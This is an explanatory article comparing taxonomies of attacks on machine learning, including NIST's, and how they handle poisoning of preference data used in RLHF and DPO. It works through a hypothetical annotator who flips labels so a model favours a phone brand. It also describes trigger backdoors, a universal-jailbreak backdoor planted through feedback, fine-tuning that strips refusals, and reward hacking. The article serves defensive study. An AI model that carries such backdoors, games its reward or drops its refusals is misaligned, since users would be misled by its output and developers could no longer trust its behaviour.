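# Taxonomies of attacks on machine learning and how they treat training on human feedback

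## How models are trained on feedback, and what counts as an attack

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer writes, so an attacker can target the data. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit this learning, and of defences against them. Its taxonomies sort attacks by when they happen, what they aim at, and what the attacker controls and knows. Most were developed around classifiers, which put each input into one of a fixed set of categories, as a spam filter does. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude also train on judgements of their outputs, and those judgements come from people and programs that an attacker may be able to influence. How well the older classes of attack fit this training depends on how it works.

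### Attacks in training and in use

In the training stage, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error on the training data. In the deployment stage, the trained model receives new inputs. A classifier usually trains on labelled examples, such as emails that somebody has marked as spam or legitimate, or photographs labelled with the name of the object in them.

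An attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system misbehave, become unavailable to others or reveal information. A spammer who rewords an email until the filter lets it through is attacking the filter, but a filter that discards a wedding invitation by mistake is not under attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes such mistakes and leaves break-ins on the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity. The attacker may well be an insider, such as a contractor whom the developer pays to rate answers.

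A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they control and what they know. For example, the attacker might be an annotator who can falsify a hundred ratings, knows nothing about the model's design and wants it to praise one brand of phone. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a full threat model in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. Their attacker wants to promote or demote chosen outcomes, and can reverse up to a fixed number of labels in a set of comparisons but cannot change the items being compared. The limit represents the cost of bribes, fake accounts or infected devices. They consider one attacker who has the whole dataset and knows the model's architecture, and another who sees only part of the data or does not know the architecture. A success rate means little without limits like these, since an attacker with control of all the training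 data could determine what the model learns.

Poisoning interferes with training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training data so the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has inserted or altered. Vassilev and colleagues give Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as the first real-world case. Tay learned from its conversations as they happened, and users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Microsoft then took it down. An attacker who can change only the labels is limited to label flipping, such as marking spam as legitimate mail.

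An evasion attack alters the input to a model that has already been trained. For example, small changes to the image of a stop sign have led vision systems to classify it as a speed limit sign. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model itself. If an outsider can work out that a person's record was in the training data of a study on a rare disease, they have probably learned that person's diagnosis.

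A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training but shows only when the input contains a trigger. In a standard example from computer vision, the trigger is a square of white pixels. The classifier labels clean photographs normally but gives the attacker's chosen label to any photograph that contains the square. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or a phrase. The attacker has to act both during training, by poisoning the data, and afterwards, by getting the trigger into an input. Tests on ordinary inputs are likely to miss the backdoor.

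### From raw text to a model trained on preferences

Developers build a chat model in several steps, and different people supply the data at each step. The clearest public account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. NIST's taxonomy still uses the InstructGPT pipeline as its example.

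In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Nobody labels this text, and it comes, in effect, from everyone who publishes on the web. An attacker can sometimes insert text by buying a web domain that a public dataset still points to and changing the content there. After pre-training, the model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

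In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains to reproduce them. Next, the model produces several responses to one prompt, and people say which they prefer. These judgments are turned into preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred one. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, so one dishonest ranking could have put up to 36 bad pairs into the dataset.

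Developers then train a reward model on the pairs. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model without its final layer, and it learns to output a single score meant to predict human preference. The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them without human involvement, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. Fitting a reward model and using it for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved model's responses.

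| Step | Data for InstructGPT | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Internet text | Authors of web pages and other public text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 prompts with model answers | Users and contractors wrote the prompts, contractors the answers |
| Preference pairs and reward model | About 33,000 prompts with ranked responses | Users and contractors wrote the prompts, models the responses; contractors ranked them |
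| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts, no human labels | Users wrote the prompts, the model the responses; the reward model scored them |

OpenAI found the roughly 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The users were customers who tried early versions of the model in a web interface and were notified that OpenAI might train on their data. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one account. This cap limits how much a single hostile account could contribute, whether or not that was its purpose.

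Recent models are trained on data from more kinds of supplier. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company used web text, material from partners, synthetic data from its own earlier models, and data created by vendors and experienced professionals. It may also use people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic (2026) reports that the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports, and mentions training exercises in which an automated system graded the model's code. Neither disclosure specifies which training steps used which sources, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the user data serves as feedback. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation of Anthropic's data summary for that model, similarly criticizes the summary for not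 listing the services through which the company collected user data. Anyone writing a threat model from public documents therefore has to guess who could corrupt the feedback.

### Three formulas

Turning comparisons into scores requires some assumption about how people choose. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x, A)$ for the reward of response $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

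$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Put in words, the chance that $A$ beats $B$ is the logistic function of the reward gap. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The model thus leaves room for disagreement: even at a gap of 2, about one comparison in eight goes the other way.

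The developer fits a reward model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over all pairs. A flipped label swaps the two rewards, so training on that pair pushes the gap between them in the wrong direction. It can also push harder than an honest label would, because the strength of each pair's push equals one minus the probability that the reward model already gives to the recorded choice. If the model already favours the truly preferred response by a gap of 2, an honest label pushes with a strength of 0.12 and a flipped one with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much.

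Reinforcement learning then uses the fitted rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard RLHF objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, viewed as a set of probabilities over possible responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The first term is the average reward of the responses $y$ that the model writes to prompts $x$ from the dataset $D$. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far its probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

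The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it trained on. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards odd responses that score well, which is one form of reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend), or collapse into giving the same high-scoring answer every time. The penalty offers only limited protection against a poisoned reward model. The exact solution of the objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and poisoning raises the reward of one response by one point, the odds of that response against any other response grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at the optimum. Real training only approximates the optimum, but a modest error in the reward can still cause a large change in behaviour.

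Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the same exact solution and solved it for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term involves a sum over every possible response and is very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that the language model can minimise directly:

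$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the starting model and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The KL penalty now enters through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, and no longer has a separate term. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO-based RLHF in tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

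*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, distinguishes RLHF, which uses preference data to train a reward model, from DPO, which uses it to train the language model itself. A poisoned preference pair therefore affects a DPO-trained model directly, and the defender has no separate reward model to examine first. The formula alone does not show whether DPO is easier to poison than RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting their own, in which case anyone who can contribute to such a dataset also supplies feedback.

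### How a preference differs from a class label

A class label is a claim about one item, for example that a photograph shows a stop sign, while a preference label only ranks two items. Both responses may be false, and the annotator may have picked the less bad one. The scores that a reward model derives from such rankings are also relative, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted comparisons. An auditor therefore has no correct absolute score to check a reward model against.

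Preferences are also subjective. Two people looking at a stop sign will nearly always agree on what it is, but InstructGPT's labellers, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. With that much honest disagreement, a dishonest label does not stand out. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned preference labels, since any of them may honestly express an unusual taste. This is hard to dispute for a single label, but a developer who can compare one annotator's record with everyone else's over hundreds of prompts has more evidence, provided that the annotator cannot keep changing accounts.

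Developers often buy preferences from contractors or collect them online from people they never meet. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker could sign up on a crowd-work site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, take a job at an outsourcing firm, pay existing annotators or create fake user accounts. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT looked for labellers who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful outputs, but a bribed labeller with good judgement could have passed it. In the variant that Rafailov and colleagues call reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the contractor in making each comparison. It follows a rubric that people wrote, so developers still have to trust and protect both the rubric and the judging model.

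Finally, feedback shapes behaviour on prompts that nobody labelled. Classifiers also generalise, but they choose from a fixed list of categories, while a reward model has to score free text on any subject. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning step, the reward model alone scored the responses to all 31,000 prompts. More than 96% of the training data was English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could follow instructions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in that data. Developers rely on this generalisation because they cannot label every request in advance. The effects of a poisoned comparison can spread in the same way, so they may appear on prompts very different from the one the attacker used.

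## The dimensions along which attacks are classified

Most academic taxonomies were built around classifiers, such as spam filters and network intrusion detectors, that sort messages or traffic into harmful and harmless, and people can usually check afterwards whether the answer was right. The annotator who wants a model to praise one brand of phone shows how far the same axes apply to human feedback. In this example, a developer pays her to compare pairs of replies. Whenever only one reply praises the phone's maker, she marks that reply as preferred. She judges all other pairs honestly, and she writes neither the prompts nor the replies.

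### Influence, violation and specificity

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks along three axes, using an intrusion detector as its running example. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which tamper with the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the learner for weaknesses without altering its training. The second, security violation, separates integrity attacks, which get intrusions classified as normal traffic, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. The third, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks on one input or a few to indiscriminate attacks, which can succeed by causing any error of the desired kind.

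Two options on each of three axes give eight classes. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates them with a spam filter that keeps retraining on incoming mail. In its causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to sell watches first sends harmless messages containing the words of the future advertisement in a different order. A filter that ignores word order learns to trust those words and later lets the advertisement through. In the causative availability attack, the spammer sends messages that mix spam with ordinary vocabulary, so the filter starts blocking legitimate mail. A spammer who only rewords his message carries out an exploratory integrity attack.

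Barreno and colleagues' example of an exploratory availability attack is a spam campaign that forges the victim's address as the sender, which fills the victim's inbox with bounced messages and angry replies. This example hardly involves learning. They found few attacks of this class on the learning parts of systems, and suspect that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to cause a denial of service.

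They also describe an attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker then chooses how to manipulate the inputs that the trained classifier will meet. In a causative game the attacker manipulates the training data as well. The outcome is a total cost to the defender,

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C\big(x, f(x), y\big)$$

where $E$ is the set of inputs on which the classifier $f$ has to perform, $y$ is the true label of input $x$, and $C$ is the cost of answering $f(x)$ when the truth is $y$. The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has. The other two axes determine where the high costs lie: on harmful inputs that get through in an integrity attack, on harmless inputs that the filter blocks in an availability attack, and on only a few inputs if the attack is targeted.

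The formula requires a true label for every input, and Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner can obtain one, for example by having people classify the training set. They add that when people label carefully by hand, it is sometimes safe to assume that the attacker cannot choose the labels. Their analysis treats human labellers as part of the defence. It covers only two classes and leaves real-valued outputs, such as those of a reward model, to future work.

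### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation and described the attacker's capability in more detail. Under their insertion model, the attacker fully controls a small number of data points, as a spammer controls his own emails. Under their alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data points, but only to a limited degree, as when somebody adds traffic to a network that many others use.

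In a footnote, Huang and colleagues mentioned a case similar to that of an annotator who mislabels data on purpose. They considered only attacks that trick honest users into mislabelling messages, because people who run a spam filter on their own mail have little reason to mislabel it on purpose. They conceded that a web mail service may have many malicious users who would mislabel messages deliberately, but they called this a type of insider threat and left it to future work.

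They distinguish between an attacker's knowledge of the learning algorithm, of the features it uses and of the data. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is out. Even partial knowledge can be enough for an effective attack. In their study of a detector for attacks on a backbone network, an attacker who could observe traffic at only one entry point raised the share of attacks that went undetected from 3.67% to 28% by adding an average of 10% to the traffic during training.

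In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2018) group these elements under the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They divide the goal into the security violation, the specificity of the attack and the specificity of the error, that is, whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the algorithm and the trained parameters. A gray-box attacker knows some of these, and a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows what the system is for, and therefore roughly what kind of data it was trained on.

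The scheme leads to a formula for the best available attack, which *Wild Patterns* gives as

$$D_c^{\star} \in \underset{D_c' \in \Phi(D_c)}{\arg\max}\; A(D_c', \theta)$$

Here $D_c$ is the data the attacker starts with, $\Phi(D_c)$ is the set of changed versions the attacker can produce (capability), $\theta$ is what the attacker knows, and $A$ measures how well a changed version serves the goal. If the annotator receives $n$ pairs, $\Phi(D_c)$ contains the $2^n$ possible ways of labelling them. The formula describes an attacker who tries to maximise $A$. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) explicitly assumes such an adversary, one who acts rationally towards a goal.

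White, gray and black boxes are still coarse categories. A commercial malware detector, for instance, may combine a publicly known architecture with private data and a mixture of known and secret features. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) therefore graded the attacker on four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL: the features she can read, the algorithm she knows, the training instances she has, and her leverage, meaning the features she can modify. They also used these dimensions to review earlier research. For attacks, they checked whether each study had stated a limit on each dimension and whether it had tested that limit. For defences, they checked which dimensions the defender tried to keep secret and which the defender tried to harden.

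FAIL assumes the attacker does not control labels. Suciu and colleagues argue that a malware author can get a program into a detector's training set, but the detector's engineers decide whether to label it malicious. They call the source of labels an oracle and give a human annotator as an example. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) lists the ability to alter labels separately from the ability to alter samples, so an attacker who is an annotator can be classified separately. It also notes that research often treats knowledge and capability as either present or absent.

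*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) focuses on poisoning and classifies about 45 attacks, nearly all from computer vision, into three categories. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error rate across clean inputs, targeted poisoning causes errors on a specific set of clean inputs, and backdoor poisoning causes errors on inputs that carry a trigger. Within these categories, the paper separates label flipping from clean-label attacks, which change only the samples. It also distinguishes victims who train a model themselves on untrustworthy data, either from scratch or by fine-tuning, from victims who hand the whole training process to an outsider. It adds the test inputs to the usual list of things an attacker might know, because some attacks work only on inputs the attacker has picked in advance.

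### What reviews of language models add

A language model's output is free text, so an attacker's goal can't be described simply as "the wrong class". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) replaces the distinction between targeted and untargeted behaviour with one between concrete tasks and meta-tasks. A concrete task is a fixed operation on the output, such as inserting a certain word. A meta-task is a property the output should have, such as containing an insult, which a function measures on a scale. The review applies the same distinction to the data the attacker selects and to the trigger. The attacker may select every text containing a given name or every text that discusses politics, and the trigger may be a fixed string or something like a change of syntax.

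One threat model has four specifications: the selected data, the trigger, the intended behaviour and deployment. Deployment covers whether the attacker supplies poisoned data or a model she has trained, and whether there is a trigger. In this model, an attacker who changes only the labels and not the text has an "identity trigger", because the trigger function returns its input unchanged.

They also list six measures for comparing attacks:

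- the success rate;
- performance on clean data;
- efficiency, which relates the effect to the amount of poisoned data;
- persistence through further training or defences;
- whether a human labeller would consider the poisoned items correctly labelled;
- stealthiness, for the data and for the model.

The list is a response to inconsistent terminology in the literature. Fendley and colleagues found that some papers use "stealthiness" to mean that a poison is hard to detect, while others use it to mean that the attacker poisons only a small share of the data. Two attacks described as stealthy may therefore have no measurable property in common.

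Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, sort attacks by whether they occur before, during or after fine-tuning. They count RLHF as fine-tuning and leave out the poisoning of pre-training data. They also distinguish four kinds of access: supplying training data, editing a model's parameters directly, distributing adapters (small sets of extra weights that people share to customise a model), and uploading data to a company's fine-tuning service. Among effects, they distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, a broad departure from the model's original safety behaviour that needs no trigger. Drift includes refusing too little, refusing too much and abnormal shifts in the model's preferences.

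### The annotator on each axis

On several axes the annotator has an obvious place. On others the answer depends on a definition.

| Axis | Scheme | Where the annotator falls | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Barreno and colleagues | Causative: she affects training and never touches a user's prompt | Clear |
| Security violation | Barreno and colleagues | Integrity, if unearned praise counts as an error | Open |
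| Attack specificity | Barreno and colleagues | One company, but any number of prompts | Open |
| Error specificity | Biggio and Roli | Specific: she wants praise for that company | Clear |
| Knowledge | Biggio and Roli | The task and her own batch, but no parameters | Clear |
| Corruption model | Huang and colleagues | A small share of the data, and only its labels | Between insertion and alteration |
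| Leverage | Suciu and colleagues | None, since she can modify no feature of the text | Misleading |
| Poisoning class | Cinà and colleagues | Label flipping, but neither indiscriminate nor fully targeted | Partial |
| Behaviour and trigger | Fendley and colleagues | A meta-task with an identity trigger | Clear |
| Stage | Li and colleagues | During fine-tuning, from the developer's side | Depends on the victim |

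Whether the annotator's attack is targeted depends on the definition. Barreno and colleagues call an attack targeted when it concerns particular inputs, and they treat this as a spectrum. The annotator falls somewhere in the middle, because she cares about a single company but cannot foresee all the ways users will bring up phones. The outcome she wants, however, is quite specific. Biggio and Roli warned in a footnote that some researchers use "targeted" to mean a specific error instead of specific inputs, and Fendley and colleagues describe targeted attacks on classifiers this way. Anyone who claims that an attack on preference data was targeted therefore needs to specify whether the prompts or the outcome were narrow.

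Integrity is harder to apply. Biggio and Roli define an integrity violation as evading detection without disturbing normal operation. This fits a bribed annotator, because the model still answers questions about cooking and tax as before, and users take its praise for the company as an honest recommendation. But an annotator who sincerely admires the company would produce the same labels without a bribe, and the reward model would learn the same scores from them. Her labels correctly report what she prefers, so she has violated nothing if integrity means that the recorded labels are true. If integrity instead means that the reward model should reflect the tastes of users at large, she has damaged it as much as the bribed annotator would.

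The 2010 cost formula cannot resolve this because the pair has no true label. Classifying by effect is more workable here, because the developer can observe what the model does but not what the annotator was thinking. But Li and colleagues report that entirely harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so anyone who classifies by effect alone will sometimes mistake an accident for an attack. Some taxonomies, including NIST's, treat intent separately.

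Sincerity affects the measurement of capability too. Suppose that 40 annotators share the work equally, that one pair in a hundred has praise for the company in only one reply, and that an honest judge would have preferred the other reply in half of those pairs. The annotator labels 2.5% of the data but reverses the honest label in only 0.0125% of it. Among the pairs that bear on the company, she reverses 1.25%, a hundred times the share. Cinà and colleagues put every attack that poisons up to 10% of the training set in their lowest band, so all three figures would fall there. If she is sincere, she has reversed no honest label of her own, and the poisoning rate is arguably zero. Fendley and colleagues' check for correct labels also fails here, because it relies on the judgement of the human labeller, who is the suspect.

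FAIL gives the oddest result. It assigns the annotator no leverage, which ought to make her harmless, even though she decides which reply wins. This happens because Suciu and colleagues defined leverage as control over an item's features and assigned the label to the oracle. A version of FAIL for preference data would need a fifth dimension for control over labels. Like the other dimensions, it would be graded, based on how many pairs the annotator labels, whether she can choose them, and whether anyone else labels them too.

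The stage at which this attack occurs depends on who the victim is. The annotator corrupts data that the developer uses for fine-tuning, so for the developer the attack occurs during fine-tuning. A customer who later adapts the released model to his own business receives a model that is already biased, so for him the attack came before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues classify attacks by effect, and under their scheme this one could be either a backdoor or drift. They now treat any condition on the input, including a topic, as a trigger, so a model that is biased only when phones come up could count as having a backdoor. If the favouritism spreads to other products or to advice in general, drift describes it better.

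### Overlapping classes and different defences

A taxonomy is useful if each case has a class, no case has two, and the defender can tell from the class what to do. The annotator's case shows gaps in coverage. The original papers also contain plenty of overlap, although Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that their dimensions operate independently. In 2006 they had defined availability attacks more broadly than integrity attacks, to include both missed intrusions and false alarms, so an attack that let enough intrusions through would belong to both classes. In 2010 they tied availability mainly to false alarms, which made the boundary clearer, but they still classified one published attack on a virus detector as both targeted and indiscriminate.

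Cinà and colleagues' overview of poisoning links indiscriminate attacks to availability and targeted attacks to integrity, which nearly merges two of the three original axes. Their third category, backdoors, is distinguished by mechanism, although a backdoor also targets the inputs that contain the trigger. Li and colleagues state that backdoors and drift can occur together.

Overlap does little harm where the defence would be the same anyway. Barreno and colleagues matched defences to classes in 2006, in a part of the paper that they called speculative. Against every causative attack they proposed regularisation, a penalty on complicated classifiers that reduces the influence of individual training points. Against targeted causative attacks they added randomness in the position of the classifier's decision boundary, so that the attacker cannot tell how far she has to push. Whether the causative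 attack violated integrity or availability made no difference to the proposed defence. A theorem by Kearns and Li, which the 2010 paper reviews, is just as indifferent to the type of violation. It says that an attacker with full control over a share $\beta$ of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from keeping its error below $\varepsilon$ if

$$\beta \geq \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

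For a permitted error of 10%, that share is about 9%. The theorem concerns error relative to true labels, so it does not apply directly to preferences.

Specificity matters more in practice because it affects which defences work. Reject on Negative Impact, an older defence against the poisoning of spam filters, discards any training item that noticeably lowers the filter's overall performance. Suciu and colleagues explain that it misses targeted attacks because each poisoned item barely changes overall performance. Their modified version measures each item's effect on one input that the model is known to have got wrong. The annotator's data would pass the original test for the same reason, and the modified test would help only a developer who already suspected a problem to do with phones.

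What the attacker can change narrows the choice of defence further. Cinà and colleagues sort more than 70 defences into six families: cleaning the training data, training in a way that limits the influence of bad points, inspecting the model, repairing the model, reconstructing the trigger, and filtering inputs once the model is in use. Reconstructing a trigger or filtering inputs achieves little against the annotator, because she planted no trigger and every prompt comes from an ordinary user. Cleaning the data is still possible, but a defender would have to examine her labels together, because she never edited a reply and a filter that scans the replies for suspicious text will find none.

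The stage at which an attack occurs also matters. In Li and colleagues' experiments, defences built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. These findings may not hold at the scale of commercial systems, because cross-lingual backdoors failed completely in their tests on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, while others had reported near-perfect results for larger models. Still, the findings give developers reason to find out when the bad data came in before choosing a remedy.

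## NIST's taxonomy and the place of feedback in it

NIST publishes its taxonomy so that people who build, test and govern AI systems can use the same terms for the same attacks, though adoption is voluntary. The taxonomy classifies the attack by the annotator who favours one phone maker as data poisoning, the same class as buying a web domain to plant text in a training set. It has no narrower class for attacks on preferences.

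Vassilev and colleagues released a first draft for comment in March 2023, the final version of that edition in January 2024, and the current edition in March 2025. NIST (2025) planned to update the taxonomy every year, but its page for the current edition lists no successor. According to that page, NIST uploaded a new PDF in April 2025 with updated author affiliations and better text descriptions of the figures. In June it reported an error on page x, the first page of the numbered index, which it intends to fix in a later revision.

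### Five bases of classification

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack takes place, the attacker's goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge. All but the first carry over from the older schemes, and NIST keeps the usual white-box, gray-box and black-box categories for knowledge.

The taxonomy divides systems into predictive AI, which assigns a category or number to each input, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It treats the two separately because how developers build a system affects where an attacker can reach it. With generative AI, one organisation may collect the data, another may train the model and a third may build an application on it.

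A reward model fits partly in each half of the taxonomy. It belongs to a generative system, but it outputs only a score. In their diagram of the InstructGPT pipeline, Vassilev and colleagues label its training as binary classification, a predictive task. Much of what they write about corrupted labels in the predictive half therefore applies to reward models. A reader who starts from the type of system will turn to the generative half and miss this material.

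The 2025 edition also gives less prominence to how a model learns. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues listed five bases for classifying attacks, one of which paired the stage of the attack with the learning method, such as supervised or reinforcement learning. The current list mentions only the stage, and the pairing now appears only in the half on predictive AI. Learning from comparisons instead of class labels would fit naturally under learning method, but neither edition includes preference learning among the methods it describes.

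### Objectives, and the change from abuse to misuse

Both halves of the taxonomy share three attacker objectives. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system work against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants. A privacy compromise exposes restricted information, including private documents that the model can read.

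NIST's 2025 definition of an integrity attack suits feedback better than its 2023 definition, under which the attack led to incorrect predictions. A preference pair has no correct answer, so it was unclear whether the annotator had caused an error. Under the 2025 definition, it is enough that the annotator intended the model to favour a phone maker and the developer did not. The definition still excludes an annotator who sincerely admires the company, because the interference has to be deliberate.

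For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth attacker objective, which it called "abuse" in 2023 and now calls "misuse enablement". Abuse meant repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends, for example to write hate speech or malicious code. Misuse enablement instead means deliberately getting around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. Vassilev and colleagues explain that these restrictions differ between models but the techniques for defeating them are often the same, so the taxonomy can cover the techniques without listing every harm.

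The 2025 edition classifies some of the 2023 edition's examples of abuse differently. Directing users to a fraudulent website, for example, is now an integrity violation. The annotator's attack could have counted as abuse in 2023, since she repurposes a general assistant as an advertisement. It does not count as misuse enablement now, because no restriction stops the model from praising a phone. The 2025 edition still lists "abuse" among its keywords.

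### What an attacker can control

NIST's taxonomy uses an attacker's capabilities to link objectives to classes of attack. Its two main diagrams show each objective as a circle, with the capabilities that serve it in the outer ring and the attacks that need each capability branching off. The taxonomy lists six capabilities for predictive AI and four for generative AI.

| Capability | Meaning | Predictive | Generative |
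|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify some of the training samples | Yes | Yes |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Query access | Send inputs and receive outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Testing data control | Alter the inputs to a finished model | Yes | No |
| Source code control | Alter the learning algorithm's code or libraries | Yes | No |
| Label limit | Supply training samples without controlling their labels | Yes | No |
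| Resource control | Alter documents or web pages that the model reads in use | No | Yes |

The generative list in the 2023 edition included source code control. The current edition replaces it with model control, which includes fine-tuning a model through a company's public service or changing weights that anyone can download. Neither edition includes the label limit on the generative list.

### The numbered index

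The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives attacks identifiers beginning with "NISTAML". Two digits after the point stand for a broad heading: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse and .05 for supply chain. Three digits stand for a class of attack, such as .023 for backdoor poisoning. The five headings mix two bases of classification, because the first four are attacker's objectives and the supply chain is a route into the system.

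A class can appear under more than one heading. Prompt injection (.018), in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads, appears under all four generative objectives. The three-digit code alone therefore does not always show the attacker's objective, so an incident record should also give the heading.

NIST expects people to rely on these codes. In a presentation of the new edition, Vassilev wrote that the index would help industry build products that check compliance, and NIST wrote in its bulletin that the index would help practitioners communicate consistently. The codes are less useful for those purposes if they group attacks that developers have to handle differently.

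Preference poisoning has no identifier of its own. The closest is .013, data poisoning, which the index lists under availability and integrity for generative AI. In the body of the document, though, .013 labels a section on availability attacks against predictive models. The section on poisoning generative models, the one that mentions RLHF, has no identifier. It is in a chapter on supply chain attacks, but under that heading the index lists only model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model directly. A developer who navigates by identifier could easily miss the passage on feedback.

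### Where feedback appears

In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues treated RLHF as a defence, recommending it against prompt injection. Their section on poisoning generative models discussed data from the web but not human feedback, though they noted briefly elsewhere that fine-tuning might also be vulnerable to poisoning.

The 2025 edition presents RLHF primarily as a stage of training. The InstructGPT diagram shows reward modelling and reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, and describes the comparisons as written by humans, small in quantity and high in quality. This wording is loose, since the contractors only ranked the responses, and the label "high quality" assumes they were honest. A second diagram shows companies adopting a finished model and aligning it themselves with human feedback, so an attacker might target those companies' annotators instead of the original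 developer's.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge in section 3.2.1 that feedback can also be a target. They write that data poisoning may affect instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers) and RLHF, both of which may deliberately draw on large numbers of people. Their example is a backdoor whose trigger acts as a universal jailbreak, getting the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. This is an advance on the 2023 edition, but the passage does not distinguish between participants who write text and those who only judge it.

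Third, Vassilev and colleagues list RLHF, along with the developer's standing instructions to the model, among the technical restrictions that attackers circumvent in misuse enablement. An attacker might do this with a cleverly written prompt. An attacker with model control can instead train the model further until it stops refusing, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention.

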